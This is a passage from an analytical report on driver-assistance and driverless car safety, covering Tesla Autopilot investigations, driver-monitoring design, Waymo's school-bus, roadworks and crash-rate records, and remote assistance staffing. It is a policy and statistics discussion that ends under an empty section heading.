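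The two sides disagree about whether a carmaker shares responsibility for a driver's misplaced trust. The estate and Angulo told the court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

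### Open investigations of Tesla's supervised system

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has been investigating several aspects of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, it began to examine whether the system can detect and respond to poor visibility. It had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The agency is concerned that the system may not detect when poor visibility is impairing it, and so may not warn the driver.

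A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that it covers 2.9 million vehicles and that by December the agency was looking into 62 complaints. Many of the drivers who crashed said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

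Electrek counts a third investigation, into gaps in Tesla's crash reporting. Poor reporting would also weaken the other two investigations, which rely partly on the same reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) described federal records of three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reported to be on. Redactions in those records limit what the public can learn. A system that was on may have caused a crash, failed to prevent it or had nothing to do with it.

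### How a car checks that someone is watching

The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but it does not measure whether the driver is watching the road. An attentive driver resting a hand lightly on the wheel on a straight road may apply too little force for the sensor to register, while a driver reading a message can pass the check with an occasional tug. Some Tesla owners have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand.

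A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention. It usually uses infrared light so that it works in the dark. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and sorts each look into a zone, such as the road ahead, a mirror or the central screen. As with Ford's system, the software can still mistake looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight for watching the road.

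The car also needs a rule for deciding when a driver has looked away for too long. Most rules start a timer when the driver's eyes leave the road. The weakness in San Antonio was that a brief look ahead reset Ford's timer to zero. If the alarm sounds after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looks down for four and a half seconds and up for a third of a second will never hear it, despite watching the road only 7% of the time.

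Vasquez's glances show how much the rule matters. In roughly the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. A three-second timer would have ignored the other 16. It would have caught her final glance about three seconds before impact. If she had then taken the average 2.7 seconds to respond, she would have had about 0.3 seconds left to brake.

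She spent about ten seconds in every 30 looking down, so a rule that added her glances together and allowed five seconds in 30 would probably have set off an alarm early in the drive. Monitoring is therefore likely to prevent more crashes by discouraging such habits than by interrupting a driver at the critical moment. However, a strict limit produces more false alarms unless the camera can tell a check of the mirrors from a look at a phone.

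If the driver ignores the first alert, usually a message on the screen, the car adds a sound and perhaps a vibration or a tap on the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down and stop. Many also have a lockout, which prevents a driver who has ignored repeated warnings from using the system for the rest of the journey or longer. Unlike a single alarm, a lockout gives a driver who likes the system a reason to keep watching.

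### What tests and trials have found

In March 2024 IIHS, the insurers' research body, published its first ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 of them poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Two were marginal, one (Lexus's Teammate) was acceptable, and none was good. The tests covered the monitoring of the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly alerts escalated, and whether a system would still run with the seat belt undone or emergency braking switched off. The institute rated design features, not accident records, so a low rating does not mean that a car crashes more often.

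The United States still has no federal performance standard for such monitoring, although the NTSB points out that IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already have strict test procedures.

The 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Homendy cites examined how drivers adapt to the alerts. The researchers lent a Tesla Model 3 for about a month each to 14 people who had never used Autopilot. Together they drove just over 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Around half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

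Most warnings stopped at the first reminder because the drivers quickly nudged the wheel. Over the weeks, they let warnings escalate much less often, but they became more likely to look away, take both hands off the wheel or do something else just before and after a warning. They had learned to nudge the wheel when the car required it and fitted their other activities around that. The study was small and tested a 2020 version of Autopilot that monitored drivers by measuring torque on the steering wheel, so it does not show that drivers would respond the same way to a good camera that monitored them.

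Cameras have not eliminated misplaced trust either. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has an eye-tracking camera and a lockout. Its hands-free driving and advertising may have attracted trusting buyers, but drivers may also have concluded that a car that monitors them so closely will alert them whenever they need to pay attention.

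### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

Defenders of monitoring can accept all of this and still argue that monitoring reduces the worst lapses. The Tesla volunteers responded to the warnings, and the longer they used the system, the less often they ignored one. A driver who must nudge the wheel every minute or so is unlikely to fall asleep for ten minutes. Even a crude timer would have interrupted Vasquez's 26.5-second glance after three seconds. Monitored drivers should also be compared with drivers of ordinary cars, who look at their phones too. The NTSB told the Senate that human error played a part in the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in the United States in 2018, and that automation and collision avoidance could significantly reduce the toll.

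This is a good argument for monitoring in any car that needs a supervisor, but it does not establish that a monitored Level 2 car is safer than the same car driven by hand with emergency braking. IIHS and a sister organisation compared crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes beyond those that simpler safety features already prevented.

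NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, offers more direct evidence about inattention. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and had enough detail on 109 of them to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of those 109, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Supervision should have prevented those 59 crashes. Because the agency reviewed crashes rather than a sample of all journeys, its figures don't show how many other crashes attentive drivers avoided.

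During that investigation Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, and in December 2023 it began sending them software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It had reports of 20 crashes in cars with the new software but no reliable crash rate from before and after the update, so the recall was not a useful test of whether stronger monitoring saves lives. Twenty crashes could indicate failure or a large improvement, depending on how far the cars had driven and how many crashes would have happened with the old software.

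Better crash figures would require better reporting. The NTSB found that Ford's remote data systems do not directly transmit whether an airbag has gone off, and that manufacturers can be slow to learn of crashes and differ in how many they report and where they get their information. A carmaker that collects more data may therefore appear to have more crashes. No federal rule requires cars to record what the automation was doing, so police and investigators may be unable to find out after a crash.

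Carmakers could produce much stronger evidence themselves. They change monitoring rules by software update, so they could give a stricter rule to a random half of otherwise identical cars and compare the two groups over the same months. Fatal crashes would be too rare to settle the question quickly, but they could count minor collisions and emergency braking, which are frequent enough.

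## What cars with nobody at the wheel have done, and how safe they are

A driverless car doesn't depend on a supervisor staying alert, but nobody on board can correct its errors. One has dragged a pedestrian, and others have entered motorway lanes closed for roadworks or driven past school buses while children were getting off. Yet Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

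### The dragged pedestrian in San Francisco

In October 2023 a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, and the programme later closed.

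The other vehicle caused the first impact, and the Cruise car may have had little chance of avoiding the second. Dragging the person afterwards was a separate failure, because a careful driver who has just hit somebody stays put until they know where that person is. A count of collisions would not include this failure, since dragging someone adds an injury but not another crash.

Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor to nine of them (22%), compared with ten of 64 crashes (16%) for Waymo. They had mileage only for Waymo, so they could not tell whether Cruise crashed more often per mile.

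### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no driver approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and drove away past the stop sign on the other side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought its cars had probably done the same thing before. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA expressed concern about "such unexpected driving behaviors".

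Waymo's engineers traced the problem to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its own monitoring detected the first known case, also on 22 September. The company installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then formally recalled them in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

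The September release may not have caused every case. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the release, the cars had another fault.

Austin has better records, because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. By 19 December they had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses at least 22 times, and children were visible in seven of the videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. That day a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Earlier in the month the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass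 School Buses* reports two or three violations after the tests and 24 in total by mid-January. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the times when pupils travel, but the company disagreed.

Human drivers pass school buses too. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, but it drove on after a remote worker gave it wrong information about the bus's signals. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The district's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

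Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its November update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The Austin figures cast doubt on that. The school district had counted 19 violations by early December and 24 by mid-January, so the weekly pace had hardly changed after allowing for the winter holiday.

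A rough calculation also suggests that Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers over the whole period. Their 24 violations in about half a school year would be around 0.7% of the city's total. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin altogether by June 2026. If the city's roughly one million people each drive the national average of some 9,500 miles a year, they cover 9.5 billion miles annually, so Waymo accounted for at most about 0.2% of the driving. Taxis spend more time than other cars on streets where buses stop, which may explain some of this threefold difference, but probably not all of it.

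On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

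The rate of incidents may have fallen sharply even though most of them came after the remedy, because only about two months passed between the faulty release and the completed correction, while incidents could accumulate for much longer afterwards, in a growing fleet. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and the months since March include the summer holiday. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because NHTSA marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the agency's filing.

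### Closed lanes and flood water

Waymo's cars have driven into roadworks on motorways. In April 2026, one car in Phoenix and then five more on a single day drove past signs closing a slip road and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put some precautions in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a neighbouring lane and entered an active construction site.

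In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the motorway, or both. The company restricted motorway driving again and updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software slows a car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.

In April, an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company was still developing a permanent remedy in May. Keeping cars away from floods is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on Waymo predicting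 where roads will flood.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her. She had minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day. It happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

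Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

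However, Waymo compared its car with a human driver in the same situation, and a cautious driver might not have been travelling at 17 mph there. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was careful enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. Fast reactions cannot fully replace slowing down in advance, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. A car braking equally hard from just under 16 mph would have stopped in the distance that this one needed to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253, or about 15.9²). It would also have arrived slightly later, when the girl would have been in a different place, so nobody can be sure that it would have missed her.

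### What crash reports leave out

Most public knowledge of driverless crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. The companies write the crash descriptions, and Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all contained redactions and that some were completely blacked out.

The companies' descriptions of crashes can also mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model identified only seven of these, although Jang had instructed it to use the point of contact alone. Its classifications tended to match the company's account of who hit whom. In at least 20 of 112 reports of crashes where an airbag deployed, the description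 did not mention the airbag, though a separate field recorded it.

Some of the data make driverless cars look worse than they are. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. A company will tow a lightly damaged automated car if it can no longer drive itself, so using towing to measure severity would overstate the harm.

The reporting rule also covers only crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anybody does not have to be reported. News reports and the buses' own cameras revealed the problem in Atlanta and Austin.

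These gaps make the safety of Tesla's robotaxis especially hard to judge. The service started in 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. To calculate a crash rate, researchers would need to know how many miles the cars had driven with and without an employee supervising them, but no national rule requires companies to publish this. A list of Tesla's reported crashes therefore cannot show whether its robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The federal inquiry into whether the Cybercab complies with safety rules will not show this either.

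### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, by Kusano and other Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo says its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The company has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026.

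Waymo counts every crash it reported to NHTSA in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault. It takes the injury-crash rate for human drivers from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

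Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about three and 58. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%.

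Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check in a preprint that has not yet completed peer review. They removed the driverless crashes that were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that 22% were or might be serious enough to report. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while operating with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%.

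The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. The two sets of human injury rates suggest another explanation.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | The same rate with Waymo's 47% adjustment | Waymo's human benchmark |
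|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

After the adjustment, the IIHS rates nearly match Waymo's benchmark in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high. This is probably because IIHS used crashes from the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Weighting by where the cars drive is defensible, but the 90% reduction Waymo claims for San Francisco depends heavily on it. Compared with the adjusted IIHS rates instead, Waymo's cars still have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes across the four cities.

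### Objections to the comparison

Teoh and colleagues point out that a car is not "safe" just because it beats an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA calls that average far too low a standard. A sober, attentive driver might be a fairer comparison, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. On the IIHS figures, careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to beat Waymo, which is possible but demanding.

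Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the human-driven cars seems to explain little of the difference.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless car crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving automated cars, compared with 66% of those involving only human-driven cars. Counting only automated cars with people inside raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone.

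Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but Waymo has a good case that they don't explain all of it.

A robotaxi might also cause crashes by braking when the driver behind does not expect it. Waymo improved least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. Its cars were in 88 that caused injuries, nearly half of all its injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 169. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did into human-driven ones, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be due to chance. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined,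 the automated car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet produces little evidence about them. If a driverless fleet causes *r* deaths per mile, the same rate as human drivers, and deaths occur independently, the chance that it drives *m* miles without one is *e*^(−*rm*). For researchers to say with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be 5% or less, so the fleet must drive at least ln(20)/*r* miles, or about 3/*r*, without a death. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles.

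A death raises the distance the fleet must drive to support the same claim, but it does not prove that the fleet is dangerous. The fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

At its present pace, Waymo must have passed 275 million miles during the summer. But the calculation requires miles without a death, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

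The human rate should also come from similar roads. A national figure covers rural roads and motorways, while most of Waymo's miles have been on city streets. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, which matches how Waymo counts its own cars. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is significantly lower. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so Waymo could claim a significantly lower rate only if its cars had been in no more than one.

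Even a conclusive result would apply only to earlier versions of the software. Waymo's fleet currently takes more than a year to drive 275 million miles, and the company changes the software several times in that period. One such change made its cars start driving past school buses. A good average over many versions is still useful evidence about the company's methods, but it does not guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

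### Fewer crashes and stranger mistakes

A crash rate combines crashes from every kind of error, so Waymo's cars could have a lower rate than human drivers and still make many errors that people would not. The cars avoid many of the crashes that human drivers cause by drinking, speeding or reading messages. On the company's own benchmark, they could have had another 800 injury crashes, all of kinds that no human driver would cause, without exceeding the human total.

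In Jang's comparison, single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes with human drivers. The driverless share was between a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on how Jang defined a serious crash. Crashes in which a vehicle turned across oncoming traffic were also less common among driverless cars, though this finding is less certain because it relies more on the language model's reading of the descriptions.

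The errors also come in clusters, because Waymo's cars share their software. Seven of them could misread a line of cones in the same way on the same day, whereas when a person misreads the cones, the driver in the next car usually reads them correctly. An update can correct every car within a couple of weeks, but it can spread a new error just as quickly.

Many of these errors do not affect the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so its cars could have passed hundreds of buses without changing its injury figures. Even if one of them had hit and killed a child who stepped out in front of it, the figures would have changed very little. A regulator therefore needs to count dangerous manoeuvres as well as crashes.

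People will probably see more strange incidents even if the cars improve. If Waymo's fleet grows fivefold, as the company plans, and each car makes half as many unusual errors, the fleet will still make two and a half times as many as before.

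## What remote staff can and cannot oversee

When a road closure or a badly parked lorry confuses a driverless car, the operating company's remote staff can either send it guidance (remote assistance) or drive it themselves (remote driving). In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Six told him that their staff do not drive the vehicles, while Tesla said that its staff sometimes do.

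### From the car's question to the answer

In remote assistance, the software keeps control of the vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise ordinary lorry drivers. Waymo's staff are less tied to any one vehicle, because they work in a pool and may deal with a different car every few seconds, according to Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, in Waymo's reply to Markey.

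When the car's software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a question, which Waymo's system passes to an available agent trained in that type of request. The agent might confirm that a passenger has got out or suggest a path round an obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data and may follow it, wait, or reject it. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and McNamara says the car usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives.

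Waymo's agents do not watch cars and wait for something to go wrong. This spares them long uneventful stretches in which people stop paying attention, but it also means nobody may be looking when a car makes an error without requesting help. The agents also do not help to avoid collisions. When a Waymo car hit a schoolgirl in Santa Monica in January, it braked by itself. NTSB investigators report that an agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

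Markey's office worries about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Such delays are serious for remote driving because the picture has to reach the driver and the command has to get back. During a 300-millisecond round trip, which comes on top of the driver's reaction time, the car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no such threshold for remote assistance. Another quarter of a second matters little to an agent who needs several seconds to study a scene. The bigger risk is that the scene changes during those seconds, so the car's own check has to be good.

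### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

About 70 agents were on duty at any moment in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo keeps the hardest jobs, such as responding to a collision or talking to the police, for a senior team in the United States. Agents in the Philippines must hold a driving licence that is valid there, but they don't need an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo says it trains these agents in local American road rules.

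Waymo has too few remote agents for the popular suspicion that people secretly drive its cars to be true. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride can have had less than two minutes of an agent's time on average. The staffing numbers don't show how often the cars ask for help, although the opinion site Human Progress concludes from them that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without it. If an answer takes 30 seconds, agents would have time to answer three questions on every ride, but the true figure could be much lower.

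McNamara argues that people would learn little about the software from a raw count of questions, because the cars resolve most of them alone and sometimes send one when they could have proceeded confidently. This is a fair objection to publishing only that count. But Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed what a car did, and Waymo withheld that figure too, calling it a trade secret.

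Motional, another robotaxi company, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The software has presumably got better at getting round obstacles, but these percentages don't measure the total number of interactions.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The clearest case of a remote worker making things worse happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, when the worker gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus's signals. NTSB investigators reconstructed the incident from video. At about 7.55 in the morning, the empty car was on East Oltorf Street, approaching the bus on the other side of the road. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

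The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, and an agent in Novi answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was at a centre in Michigan, so this error is not evidence against the staff in the Philippines. A slow connection also seems an unlikely cause, because the bus stood with its signals on while one vehicle after another passed it. The agent may have looked too quickly. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and the time measure could encourage haste. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

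All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and its software can reject the path. In Austin, the car's query concerned the same fact it needed to check the answer, so it had little basis for overruling "No", except perhaps its own earlier decision to stop.

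Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus. That would double the work on those questions, and two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake.

### When the remote person drives

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an American agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

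Tesla's staff can do more. Karen Steakley, the company's director of public policy, told Markey that they may take direct control of a car only when every other kind of help has failed. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

Tesla has reported five collisions to NHTSA in which a remote operator was driving. The first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The table also includes the two latest cases, from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

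| Date and place | Why or where the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
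| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | In an alley, between a utility pole and a skip | The skip | 1 mph |

None of the cars was carrying a passenger, although Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that the first two had a safety monitor on board. The speed limit probably helped keep the damage small, but it did not prevent the crashes.

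The data in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) consist of crash reports. Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision, but this would be true however well the operators drove. Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers ended without a collision, so nobody outside the company can calculate the collision rate.

A rough comparison is still possible using the 43 robotaxi crash reports that Motorhead (2026) counted by late November in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla. Remote operators were driving in five of them, or about 12%. If remote driving really is a last resort at walking or jogging pace, it must account for far less than 12% of the fleet's mileage, so the operators crash more often per mile than the software does. But they also drive in harder situations, since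 in four of the five cases the car had already stopped or could not proceed. To judge the operators fairly, Tesla would need to compare them with employees who go to stranded cars and drive them away from similar places.

Motorhead also found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. The companies chose not to drive their cars remotely, so this is not evidence that their staff would do it better.

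These crashes are easy to miss in the official records. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), a copy of Tesla's filing on the tree stump, lists the operator as remote but also lists the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged". Two of the other filings mention a remote operator only in the written description. Anyone who counted crashes from the coded fields alone would blame the software for the remote operators' actions.

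### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance is cheap to staff because cars rarely need it at the same moment. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 cars each request help once every 20 minutes and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Staff would then receive 50 requests a minute, and an average of 25 people would be busy at any time.

The company needs more than 25 people on duty because questions do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, the standard formula for such queues (Erlang C) implies that about one question in four has to wait with 30 people on duty, and about one in 25 with 35.

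Now suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across the city, and each car requests help every two minutes of driving. Answering every request promptly would take 250 people. The 35 on duty can answer 70 requests a minute, which is as many as 140 moving cars send. If every car stands still until it gets an answer, the fleet settles at about 140 cars moving and 860 stationary. Each car waits about 12 minutes for an answer, drives for two minutes and stops again.

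If the cars could resolve four in five of their queries without help, as Waymo's cars apparently do with most of theirs, the same 35 people could keep about 700 cars moving. A company can get the same benefit by programming a firm rule for the situation, such as treating a junction with dead lights as an all-way stop, so that the car doesn't need to send a query.

Zoox monitors its remote staff's workload and, when they are stretched, will bring in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Waymo also moves work to another centre when one fails. Moving work solves a staff shortage at one centre, but a citywide blackout creates extra questions for staff to answer, and another centre can take them on only if it has people to spare. Taking cars off the road is more reliable if the company does it before the cars are stuck in traffic.

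Adding remote staff does not help if the connection fails. Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all told Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state unaided, usually by pulling over or stopping. This is sensible for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it in the same few streets could block buses and fire engines, even if each car worked as designed. Motional can send people to a car that its remote staff cannot free, but they would have to get through the same traffic.

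Staffing will matter more as fleets grow. At Waymo's February ratio, the 20,000 cars it wants by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty at a time. McNamara expects to need proportionally fewer because better software has already reduced questions per mile. But as the company employs fewer agents per car for ordinary days, it will also have fewer per car when a blackout causes a surge in questions.

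### Errors that produce no question

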